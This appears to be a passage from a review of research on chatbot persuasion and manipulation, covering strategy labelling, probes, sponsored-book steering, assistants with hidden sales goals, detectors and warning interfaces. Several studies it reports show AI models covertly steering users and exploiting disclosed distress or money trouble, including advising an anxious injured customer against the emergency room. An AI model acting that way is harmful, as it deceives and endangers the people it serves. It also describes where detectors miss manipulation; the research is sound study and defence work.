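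Suppose two labels fit equally well in 40 of 100 turns and only one fits in the other 60. A checker could accept every label from a careful annotator, but two careful annotators who worked independently and picked at random between equally good labels would agree on only about 80 turns.

The models' disagreements suggest that something like this happened. If each turn had a single correct label and all three models were right on 84% of turns, their errors could affect at most 48% of turns, so they would agree on at least 52%, but they agreed on 34%. Either the other two models were much less accurate than the one the expert checked, or many turns have more than one acceptable label. The sample also covered every strategy the model had used, so it overrepresents rare ones, and 84% isn't an estimate for the whole collection.

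### Strategies and donations

Because every turn had a label, Petrova and colleagues could test whether dialogues containing a given category more often ended in a donation. None of the 11 categories was significantly linked to donation after correction for multiple tests.

They also put the categories together in one regression and measured its fit with a pseudo R²:

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the categories / log-likelihood without them)

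A pseudo R² of 0 means that knowing the categories doesn't help to predict who donates, and 1 means perfect prediction. The result was about 0.015, with the typical probability that the model gave to the actual outcome rising from 50.1% to 50.7%. Adding how positive and how interested the other person sounded raised the pseudo R² to 0.082, which is still low.

Part of the reason is that whether a strategy is present is a crude measure. A typical dialogue contained four or five strategies, and appeals to norms, morality or values occurred in 72% of dialogues. Labelling errors also make any real relationship look weaker. If the errors are unrelated to donating, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the labels' reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.14.

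Guilt induction stood out among the individual strategies for its link to fewer donations. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 dialogues that Qwen3 labelled as containing it, compared with 56.0% of the rest. The gap was also about 23 points with each of the other models' labels, although Mistral Small applied the label to only 35 dialogues and Phi-4 to 36. Only 16 dialogues got the label from all three models. The similar gaps make it unlikely that the result came from an oddity in how one model labelled guilt. But the three results aren't independent, because the models labelled the same conversations.

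Nor do they show that guilt put people off. A persuader whose first few arguments have failed may turn to guilt because the other person is already refusing. The timing fits this explanation:

| First use of guilt | Dialogues | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 913 | 56.0% |
| Early in the dialogue | 37 | 45.9% |
| In the middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |

Only the last group differed significantly from the dialogues without guilt. When guilt appeared early, and so was less likely to be a response to refusal, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

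The opposite problem affects reciprocity, which had the clearest positive link, with donations in 72.2% of dialogues. The paper's example of it begins "That's great!" and goes on to offer to match the other person's donation. By then, the other person had presumably agreed to give. (The 2019 scheme would call the same offer self-modelling.)

Petrova and colleagues tried to account for the other person's mood by adding sentiment and interest to the regression, and guilt appeals were still associated with fewer donations. But guilt appeals can worsen that mood, so the adjustment may remove part of their real effect. The remaining association may also come partly from people who were never going to give. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

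They also report smaller donations after appeals to guilt, but those amounts are doubtful. Their mean donation is $2.17, while the original paper reports $0.35 and says that participants could not give more than their task payment.

### Reading strategies from a model's activations

Probes, which read a model's internal activity, can look for persuasion strategies as well as successful persuasion. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (August 2025) trained a linear probe for this on activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024.

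As the model reads a conversation, each of its layers represents the current token as a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe turns this list into one score per strategy and converts the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Training changes only *W* and *b*, and softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the probe is so small, about 100 examples of each class were enough. GPT-4o wrote the examples, which covered logical, emotional and credibility strategies.

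In one charity dialogue, the predicted probability of a credibility appeal peaked at turns 11, 17 and 19, and the persuader made such an appeal each time. The probability was also fairly high before turn 10, although the persuader made no clear appeal to credibility there.

Measuring accuracy across the dataset was harder. A human annotator and GPT-4 agreed only weakly on strategy labels from the charity dialogues (kappa 0.33), so the researchers compared the probe with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, instead of with human labels. At each turn, they averaged the probe's probabilities over all the dialogues and measured how far that average was from GPT-4.1 Nano's. On most turns, the probe came closer than Llama did when asked to name the strategy.

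That is some evidence that the model's activity contains information that is missing from its answers. But averages can match even when every individual label is wrong. For example, if the reference labels are emotion for one dialogue and credibility for another, and the probe swaps them, the averages are still identical.

The reference also has faults. It found mostly emotional appeals in the first three turns, even though these are largely greetings. The 1,341 sentences that the 2019 annotators had marked with the same three kinds of appeal would have been a better test.

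The paper's probe for successful persuasion can make mistakes. In one dialogue, its estimate correctly fell sharply when the person refused to donate, but rose again when the two said goodbye, apparently because "Have a nice day!" sounds agreeable.

The practical advantage of probes is speed. If a chatbot is already processing the conversation, a probe can use its activations and adds very little computation. But running a probe requires access to those activations, so an outside auditor can't use one on a chatbot that is available only through its public interface.

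### Techniques in everyday advice

Audits apply the same labelling methods to chatbots' replies. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines how often chatbots use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. Its 40 questions came from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered simulated users who each followed one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. Each combination of question, model and style ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

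Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot turns. Logical appeal was the most common, at 68.9%, except in conversations about mental health, where encouragement was. Only 63.4% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts contained a technique.

The labels came from a pipeline with an accuracy@3 of 98.1% and a precision@3 of 58.3%, measured against two experts on 53 chatbot replies. Gemini could give each reply up to three labels. Accuracy@3 usually means the share of replies with at least one correct label, and precision@3 the share of all labels that are correct.

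Suppose Gemini gives three labels to each of four replies, and the numbers of correct labels are 1, 2, 2 and 2. Every reply has at least one correct label, so accuracy@3 is 100%. But only 7 of the 12 labels are correct, so precision@3 is 58.3%. The audit's 98.1% would correspond to 52 of the 53 replies.

Even these figures are based on a lenient standard, which counted a label as correct if either expert had chosen it. Roughly two in five labels matched neither expert. The share of replies with a logical appeal and the differences between chatbots are therefore uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models in the audit.

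The finding that techniques are nearly universal depends mostly on what counts as a technique. The labelling prompt's example of a logical appeal is a step-by-step explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. By that standard, a chatbot that explains anything is using a persuasive technique, so the figure of 82% for the forum where people ask for explanations is unsurprising. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive.

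The comparison with people has further problems. Gemini's accuracy@3 was only 73.3% on Reddit comments, so it may have missed more techniques there. The audit also doesn't adjust for length, and a long reply has more room for techniques than a one-line comment. Using simulated users may also affect the results, since Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated users as with real ones in their own experiments.

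The audit is more informative about how a chatbot's replies change when it is prompted to persuade. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies, framing rose by 18 points, and questions that invited the user to reflect fell by about 18 points, to 3.7%. A drop in these questions might be a better sign that a chatbot has begun to persuade than a rise in logical appeals or framing.

### Chatbots that promote sponsored books

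Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recorded the real choices of 2,012 people in the US who were asked to pick an e-book from a catalogue, using either a search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed any steering |
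|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The instruction to persuade caused the difference, since the researchers assigned it at random and switching from search to chat alone had little effect. The labels didn't significantly reduce sponsored choices.

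To find out how the chatbots promoted or disparaged books, Salvi and colleagues defined 11 strategies. Three models from early 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the strategies in each book description. A strategy counted only if all three models identified it.

Requiring the models to agree removes false alarms, but it can only lower recall, because a case is lost if any one model misses it. If each model found 90% of the true cases and their misses were independent, all three would find the same 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice, models tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the loss is smaller.

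On 75 descriptions that two researchers had labelled, the three models together had an average precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.92. The recall is inflated, however, because the human labels also had to be unanimous. A description that only one researcher had marked counted as a negative, so many of the cases that the models were likely to miss did not lower their recall.

"Understated description", a flat summary that gives no reason to read the book, shows how much this matters. The published figures imply that both researchers applied this label to 23 descriptions and that only one of them applied it to another 12. The models found 18 of the 23, a recall of 0.78. If the label was also correct for the 12 disputed descriptions, recall would be between 0.51 and 0.63. Counts of the more subjective strategies are therefore probably too low.

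In the chats where the bot had to promote sponsored books, it praised nearly all of them. Strong praise was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. Yet praise didn't predict which book people picked, probably because there were almost no conversations without it to compare. When a technique is used almost every time, it can be very effective without any correlation showing it.

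How the bot treated the rival books was a better predictor of the user's choice. If the other strategies were the same, a chat was about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice when the bot hedged about every rival and no sponsored book than when it hedged equally about both. Describing rivals flatly had the next largest effect, at 19 points, followed by tailoring the pitch to the user's tastes, at 12.

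These are also associations, because Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned the instruction to persuade but not the strategies, which the chatbot chose in response to the user. Someone who describes their tastes in detail gives the chatbot more information to use, and may also be easier to please.

### Manipulative cues and their effects

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues come closest to testing the techniques themselves, because some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to use them. All the chatbots ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025. In one condition, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In another, it had the same kind of goal and instructions not to deceive, but no instruction to use the cues. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of chatting.

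An LLM judge checked the conversations about public policy for eight cues, including guilt, fear and false urgency. The outcomes in the table come from the published counts and odds ratios, pooled across the UK, the US and India. The figures for changes in views cover only people whose starting opinion made the change possible.

| Public policy experiments | Told to use cues | Given only the goal | Information cards |
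|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | no chatbot |
| Held their view more strongly | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up part of their bonus as a donation | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The chatbot used cues more than three times as often when told to, but none of the outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbot conditions. Judging the chatbots by their cue counts would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in their influence.

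The instruction to use cues sometimes mattered elsewhere. In the health experiments, 55% of those who could switch to the other food supplement did so when the chatbot was told to use cues, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues didn't count cues in health or finance because they had checked the judge only on policy conversations, so the extra influence might have come from the cues or from something else that the longer instructions changed.

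The cues also differed in how they related to the outcomes. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those that blamed an out-group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user, were associated with more belief change. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests. The problem with the charity dialogues also applies here, because the chatbot may have tried guilt on the people who were resisting it. Adding up all eight cues would hide these differences by counting an appeal to guilt and an attack on an out-group as equal amounts of manipulation.

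The judge was reliable only on clear cases. Its accuracy was 94.8% on examples that experts had chosen as clear, but 57.3% on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of the harder replies, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (an alpha of 0.15), and they agreed with ordinary raters no more than chance.

Errors of this kind affect a single count more than a comparison. The rate that a judge reports depends on its recall and on how often it flags innocent replies:

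reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reported 30.3% and 8.8% would correspond to true rates of about 34% and 5%. With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rates would be about 50% and 13%. The true rates are uncertain, but the chatbot instructed to use cues has a much higher rate in both cases.

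A count of cues can therefore show that a chatbot's behaviour has changed, such as after an update or a new instruction, if the judge makes the same kinds of error before and after. That is doubtful when the texts are as different as Reddit comments and chatbot replies. Akbulut and colleagues also argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and on that view a rise in cues matters regardless of outcomes.

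Counting techniques can't show how much they influenced anyone. To measure that, researchers have to vary a technique while keeping the rest of the conversation as similar as possible. In the charity task, they could tell a random half of the persuaders to use guilt at the same early turn, before anyone has refused, and then compare donations between the two halves.

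## Assistants with a hidden sales goal: detection from the conversation alone

A business can give its chatbot a goal that customers never see, such as selling an upgrade. Anyone checking the chatbot from outside can see only the conversation. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to find out whether the conversation is enough, using simulated chats and human labels.

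### Told to manipulate, persuade or help

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B wrote each chat, including the user's side. The prompt described a scenario and the bot's goal. In one scenario, an airport assistant tries to sell a family a fast pass through security. The prompt also included an instruction for the bot to use one of seven manipulative tactics, to be persuasive, or to be helpful. The tactics, which include guilt-tripping, peer pressure and gaslighting, come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation.

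Seven paid annotators then rated how manipulative the bot was. They found manipulation in 84% of the chats where the bot was prompted to use a manipulative tactic, 75% where it was prompted only to persuade, and 10% where it was prompted to help. Gaslighting was the most common tactic in the persuasion-only chats (56%), followed by playing on fear (27%) and guilt-tripping (26%).

The gaslighting figure is somewhat uncertain. The annotators' definition was making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. This might include a bot that merely disagrees with a user's plan and recommends another. Agreement on this label was also low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, compared with 0.61 for manipulation in general.

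Contro and colleagues wanted a detector small enough to run on a user's device. Their best one used BERT, an encoder from 2018, to represent each sentence and a small network to process the sentences in order. Its F1 across the seven tactics and the general label was 0.61, which they considered comparable to the 0.62 that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved with instructions alone.

Gemini, however, scored 0.91 on whether a chat was manipulative at all, and the small detector scored 0.81. The published rates imply that at least two thirds of the chats were manipulative, so always answering "manipulative" would have given an F1 of at least 0.80. The small detector did better than Gemini on some tactics, such as gaslighting (0.75 against 0.63), but it tended to mark either every tactic in a chat or none. In the version published in 2026, Contro, Deol and colleagues conclude instead that larger models are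 the best detectors and that small ones need more work.

Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), three members of the same team at King's College London, studied covert sales tactics in 630 simulated conversations in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* In a third of the conversations the user asks for a recommendation, in another third the bot brings up a product unprompted, and in the rest it recommends nothing. A small trained model sorted 78.6% of the conversations correctly into these three categories. GPT-4 sorted 65.4% correctly with instructions alone and 86.4% with one example of each kind. The 21-point gain from three examples suggests that GPT-4 could already recognise a sales pitch and mainly needed to learn where the researchers set the boundaries between the categories.

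An unrequested recommendation can still be honest and useful. To show that a hidden goal has distorted a chatbot's advice, researchers need to know what it would have recommended without that goal.

### Setting the goal against the model's own advice

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an assistant's advice with and without a hidden sales goal. In its main example, an airline offers a customer either a $420 refund or a travel voucher worth $150. The customer asks the airline's assistant which to choose and mentions being very short of money. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, the assistant began "Considering how tight things are right now" and strongly suggested the voucher.

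The customer's money trouble is a reason to take the larger sum, and the assistant turned it into a reason to take the smaller one. Jiang and colleagues call this vulnerability-targeted manipulation. Their method for producing and measuring it has four steps:

1. Ask a model to choose between two options, 20 times, without giving it a goal. Keep the scenario only if at least 12 answers are clear and at least 80% of those favour the same option.
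2. Make the other option the operator's goal, where the operator is the business running the assistant.
3. Write pairs of customer messages that differ in one sentence. One version discloses a vulnerability, and the control says the opposite.
4. Collect the model's replies to both versions, with and without the goal.

The goal is always the option that the model would normally advise against, so a rise in recommendations for it must come from the operator's instructions. This design leaves out goals that agree with the model's own advice, but many people would also object if an assistant used someone's anxiety to hurry them into a good purchase.

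The team wrote 540 scenarios in 12 areas of life, including travel, health and housing, and tested 15 models. Of the 8,100 combinations of model and scenario, 7,745 passed the first step. Each of these produced 80 replies, for a total of 619,600. There were two replies for every combination of four disclosures, two versions of the message and five versions of the operator's instructions, one of which contained no goal.

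### Measuring who gets targeted

An assistant that exploits more customers once it has a sales goal may be using whatever any customer tells it. For example, it might tell a customer who says money is not an issue that they might as well take the upgrade. The controls are meant to distinguish this general opportunism from targeting of vulnerable customers.

Jiang and colleagues use a difference-in-differences, which compares the rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers with the rise for their controls:

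targeting effect = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

V is the share of replies to vulnerable customers that exploit the disclosure, and C is the share for controls. The subscript 1 means the assistant has a goal, and 0 means it does not.

Suppose an assistant without a goal exploits 3% of customers who are short of money and 2% of those who aren't. With a goal, the rates rise to 23% and 12%. The targeting effect is (23 − 3) − (12 − 2), or 10 percentage points. If both rates had risen by 20 points, the effect would be zero, even though the assistant would be exploiting customers far more often.

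The table gives the effects when the operator stated its goal plainly. For the last column, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite classified 50,000 of the sentences that used a disclosure. GPT-5.4 mini classified a sample of 1,000, and its classifications agreed fairly well with Gemini's (kappa 0.67). Both models were among the 15 tested.

| What the customer disclosed | Effect in nine open models | Effect in six closed models | Typical tactic |
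|---|---|---|---|
| Too anxious to think straight | +6.7 points | +8.7 points | Promising emotional relief |
| Money extremely tight | +10.4 | +9.0 | Presenting a cost as a saving or investment |
| Little understanding of the subject | −3.4 | −6.8 | Flattery, or appeals to authority and what others do |
| Nobody to talk it through with | 0.0 | −0.6 | Offering to be someone the customer can rely on |

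The effects for lack of knowledge are negative, which means the hidden sales goal increased exploitation more among customers who said they knew the subject well. Apparently, an assistant can easily turn a customer's claim of expertise into a compliment and then into a reason to buy.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' disclosed distress or money trouble to do it. The open models pushed the goal option in 54.1% of replies when the operator asked them to, up from 13.9% without a goal. The three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. In one case, a customer with a head injury said they were very anxious, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cited that anxiety as a reason to sleep it off at home rather than go to the emergency room.

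The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the goal in no more than 2.1% of replies under any of the instructions. GPT-5.4 mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies under the plain instruction, but it treated customers who were short of money better than their controls. It told one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Most of the models tested obeyed the operator at vulnerable customers' expense, but these two results show that language models do not inevitably do so.

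The effects also depended on the kind of goal. In the open models, distress had its largest effect (14.5 points) when the goal was a costlier or faster option. Money trouble had its largest effect (12.7 points) when the goal was to skip some protection, such as an inspection or a second opinion. An assistant can present the costlier or faster option as a way to stop worrying, and skipping the protection as a way to save money.

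### Three tasks for a detector

Customers are poor at detecting a hidden sales goal themselves. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only about a fifth of people noticed any steering when the chatbot was promoting sponsored books. Those who did notice were usually right about what it was promoting, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. An automatic detector might therefore help by alerting people who don't become suspicious on their own.

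Jiang and colleagues assume that the detector can read the conversation but not the operator's instructions, as would be true of a browser extension or a consumer agency reading complaints. They give it three tasks:

- **Screening.** Among all replies, find those that push an option by exploiting a disclosure.
- **Separating exploitation from ordinary selling.** Among replies that push an option, decide which ones exploit a disclosure. Praising the voucher because it never expires would be ordinary selling. Recommending it because money is tight would not.
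- **Attribution.** Decide whether a push comes from an operator's goal or is one the model would have made anyway.

Tracing a push to the operator was fairly accurate when the operator had stated its goal plainly, but unreliable when it had concealed the goal.

The labels for all three tasks depend on individual sentences. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, were given each reply and the option that was the goal. They first judged whether the reply steered the customer towards that option, then checked each sentence for whether it used the disclosure as a reason to take the option, to decide immediately or to stop asking other people. Sympathising with the customer or explaining the costs didn't count.

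The two models agreed well on which replies pushed the goal (alpha 0.85) and less well on which ones exploited a disclosure (alpha 0.60). Two people who labelled 300 of the replies also agreed more on pushing the goal (kappa 0.90) than on exploitation (kappa 0.69). Where the two people agreed on exploitation, the models' joint label nearly always matched theirs (kappa 0.89).

That last figure is reassuring only about clear cases, because the comparison covers 252 replies and leaves out those on which people disagreed. The detection tests also exclude any reply on which the two labelling models disagreed. The detectors were therefore not tested on many of the hardest replies, which would probably have lowered their scores.

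### Trained detectors against zero-shot judges

Separating exploitation from ordinary selling was the hardest of the three tasks for the trained detectors when the goal was plain. Jiang and colleagues trained the detectors on 5,252 replies from the nine open models and tested them on replies in new scenarios, including some from GPT and Gemini models, which were not in the training data. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

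| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, reply only | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| DeBERTa, reply only | 79.3% | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa, customer's message and reply | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| Three small open models, zero-shot | 51.8% to 53.2% | 53.8% to 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, zero-shot | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, zero-shot | 61.6% | 64.3% |

DeBERTa, a small encoder from 2021, beat two commercial models from 2026 by about 20 points. Current language models can still recognise exploitation under at least some conditions, because language models also produced the labels, and people mostly agreed with those labels.

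The labelling models had a much easier task than the zero-shot judges because they were told which option the operator wanted and assessed one sentence at a time. The judges had to decide whether a whole reply used the customer's situation to push one option. Three of the judges were also much smaller than the labelling models, and the other two were low-cost versions of commercial models. None of the judges received labelled examples, while DeBERTa had thousands, the same advantage that fine-tuned models had on MentalManip.

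The comparison shows that a cheap trained detector is much better at this task than a cheap model with a short prompt. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a leading model as a judge. They also don't report what happens if a judge gets the sentence-by-sentence instructions, or if the labelling models answer the single question. Either test would show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the models.

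In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how much a judge's instructions can affect detection. They created replies that each contained one of ten kinds of covert influence, such as emotional or commercial manipulation, and an equal number of clean replies. The judge received either the definition of the relevant kind, all ten definitions, or only a general question about manipulation.

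| F1 by what the judge knew | The relevant definition | All ten definitions | General question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

o3 missed 52% of the manipulative replies when asked the general question and 22% when given the relevant definition. The newer GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4.1 in any column.

These scores are far higher than those of the judges in Jiang and colleagues' test, who were also told what to look for. The innocent replies may explain much of the difference. Those in *Unknown Unknowns* contained no intended manipulation, whereas those in the voucher study were also sales pitches, and many mentioned the customer's situation. A judge that flags any reply that sounds pushy would do well on *Unknown Unknowns* but no better than chance in the voucher study.

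### When the labels cause part of the gap

A trained detector also far outperformed a zero-shot model at finding advertisements in chatbot answers. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) collected answers from two AI search engines and had GPT-4 insert advertisements into some of them. A small trained model found 97% of the advertisements, and 98% of its flags were correct. GPT-4, with no training for this task, found 77%, and 48% of its flags were correct.

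The team showed three annotators 50 of GPT-4's false alarms without telling them that these were false alarms. A majority judged GPT-4 correct in 26 cases. Some of the original answers already read like advertising, presumably because the search engines had drawn on companies' own websites. The official label recorded whether the researchers had inserted an advertisement, but GPT-4 flagged promotional language. If the same proportion held for all its false alarms, its precision would rise from 48% to about 75%.

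The trained model, by contrast, had an advantage because it could learn patterns in how the program inserted advertisements. For example, GPT-4 introduced 399 of the advertisements with the words "for those who".

Some detectors that rely on such habits fail when the writing changes. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested detectors on advertisements by newer models and in unfamiliar styles. A simple detector based on word lists found 91% of the original advertisements but only 43% of those in the hardest new set. The best detector, a ModernBERT encoder that tags each token, found at least 98.8% in every set. It was less accurate at identifying which words named the product, named the advertiser or were promotional, with an F1 of about 0.80 on the original advertisements.

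Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check by having another model paraphrase the replies. AUROC for DeBERTa and a second encoder, RoBERTa, fell by 1.3 points on average, or 3.2 points when the paraphrases also avoided giveaway phrases such as "since you" and "given your". The encoders had therefore learned more than a few stock phrases.

Small trained detectors clearly beat large models here but lost to them in *ChatbotManip*. One likely reason is the amount of training data, since Contro and colleagues had only 553 annotated chats, averaging more than 700 tokens each. Another is the kind of label. Their annotators gave a general impression of whether a bot was manipulative, and large models are trained on a great deal of text in which people form such impressions. Jiang and colleagues' labels follow a narrower rule about how one sentence uses one fact, which a model can learn from examples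 but is unlikely to infer from a short question.

### Why the customer's message matters

The words "considering how tight things are right now" exploit a disclosure only if the customer has said something about money. To test whether a detector could take this into account, Jiang and colleagues replaced the disclosure in each message with its opposite and kept the reply the same. The airline customer would say that money is not an issue, then receive the same advice about how tight things are. The two labelling models judged the new pairs, and most of the labels changed.

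Each reply appeared once as exploitative and once as not, so a detector given only the reply was inevitably right 50% of the time. A detector given only the customer's message was right 59.1% of the time, and DeBERTa reached 96.1% when given both the message and the reply.

The swapped conversations often make little sense, and the labelling models rated only 14.3% of them natural. DeBERTa could therefore have succeeded by detecting replies that didn't fit the message, without learning anything about exploitation. Its accuracy was still 93.7% on those rated natural, which makes this explanation less likely, though a mismatch could be a useful clue even there.

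The test shows that a detector can use the context when the reply alone isn't enough, but not how often that happens. In the main test, adding the customer's message raised DeBERTa's accuracy by only 3.7 points. An assistant that exploits a customer's disclosure usually mentions it, so the reply already contains most of what the detector needs.

### Unfamiliar vulnerabilities

Real customers disclose many things besides the four in the study, such as a bereavement, an illness or a divorce. To measure how well detectors work on disclosures absent from their training data, the team trained them on three of the four and tested them on the other. AUROC was 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four.

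As the table of targeting effects shows, assistants tend to use a different tactic for each vulnerability, which may be why the detectors had trouble. A detector trained only on promises of relief and talk of savings may not classify an offer of companionship as pressure. Even for the four familiar situations, AUROC fell by 6.2 points when customers described them in phrases absent from training.

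Unfamiliar models were much less of a problem. DeBERTa, trained only on open models, correctly classified 85.3% of GPT replies and 84.7% of Gemini replies when it could also read the customer's message. An auditor can therefore train a detector on open models and use it on commercial ones, but the training data should cover as many kinds of customer as possible.

Srivastav and colleagues got worse results with simpler trained classifiers. For several kinds of influence, F1 fell below 0.15 when the same behaviour appeared in a new context. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that shared some vocabulary with manipulative ones.

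### More misses where customers are vulnerable

Even with the customer's message available, DeBERTa missed a larger share of exploitative pushes when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability than when they had said the opposite. The table shows the shares missed.

| Disclosure | Open models: vulnerable | Open models: control | Closed models: vulnerable | Closed models: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
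| Distress | 19.2% | 15.8% | 17.6% | 8.0% |
| Money | 28.6% | 10.4% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| Knowledge | 28.5% | 15.7% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Nobody to ask | 15.0% | 8.1% | 13.7% | 8.8% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathy makes these cases harder to detect. Both decent and exploitative replies to an anxious customer mention the anxiety. "I understand this is stressful, so take your time" and "I understand this is stressful, so let's get it settled today" start the same way, but the second pushes the customer to decide quickly. Assistants rarely have a reason to mention that a customer is calm, so a reply that does is probably using the calmness to sell something.

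This difference could also hide targeting from an auditor who relies on the detector. Suppose a closed model exploits 20% of customers who are short of money and 14% of those who are not. With the miss rates in the table, and ignoring false alarms, the detector would catch exploitation of 13.9% of the first group and 13.5% of the second, shrinking a real difference of 6 points to 0.4. Jiang and colleagues recommend either lowering the threshold for flagging replies to customers who disclose distress or money trouble, or having a person review those replies. A lower threshold would wrongly flag more sympathetic replies, which an auditor would least want to punish.

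### One conversation or a thousand

On a more realistic mix of replies, in which only 9.1% were exploitative pushes, the best screening detector had a precision of 65% and a recall of 67%. This means it flagged about 3.6% of the innocent replies. If 1% of replies were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

A general-purpose judge would have the same problem. When told which kind of influence to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of cases in Srivastav and colleagues' test and flagged 10% of clean replies. If 5% of replies were manipulative, about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

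An agency investigating a company could get around this by collecting many conversations. At the screening detector's error rates, an assistant that never exploited anyone would receive about 36 flags in 1,000 replies, and one that exploited 9.1% of its customers would receive about 93. If the agency had checked that assistants that don't exploit customers in the same line of business really do receive about 36, it could be fairly confident that the second assistant had a problem, without being sure about any particular reply. The airline customer has only one reply to help them make a decision about $420. Even if the assistant exploited 9.1% of its customers, about one warning in three would be mistaken.

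## Naming the technique to the user during the chat: DISARM and the warden experiments

A correct warning would help the airline customer only if it changed what they believed or did. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tested this with DISARM, an interface that names a chatbot's manipulative techniques to the user during the conversation. People who used it moved much less towards the chatbot's hidden aim than people who chatted without it. But DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans, which an outside detector wouldn't have access to. Two other experiments from 2026 used warnings from real detectors, and one of them also measured the downsides of the warnings when the assistant was honest.

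### What the user sees

DISARM looks like an ordinary chat for the first three replies. Then a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Tags also appear under any earlier replies that used a technique, so the user learns that the manipulation began before the warning. After a short tutorial, the user decides how much more to read.

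In an invented example, someone new to a city asks how to meet people, and the chatbot replies that most people their age have already moved to paid apps. A small "social" tag appears under the reply. If the user clicks "Scan", DISARM highlights the words about people their age and names the technique, bandwagon. It explains that a popular choice can feel safe, and on a line below it gives the motive the technique may serve, here commercial. DISARM also highlights every other reply that used social pressure and dims the rest.

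A separate summary, laid out like a nutrition label, covers the whole conversation. It lists the techniques and motives, gives the share of replies that used a technique, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. It stays collapsed in a corner unless the user opens it, and appears in full when the conversation ends.

### The 17 techniques and the 12 interviews

The techniques come from PUPPET, the taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Its 17 entries include emotional techniques such as fear, guilt, flattery and pity; cognitive ones such as framing, scarcity and foot-in-the-door; and social ones such as authority and bandwagon.

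An honest adviser might also use many of these techniques. They become suspicious when they serve a hidden aim, so the motive that DISARM displays may matter as much as the technique's name.

PUPPET also tested whether detecting manipulation reveals how much people are being swayed. The researchers had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice and measured how much their beliefs changed. They then scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier detection frameworks, including MentalManip and *CLAIM*. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.14). DISARM's tags therefore can't show users how much the chatbot is affecting them, and neither could the cue counts in the Google DeepMind experiments.

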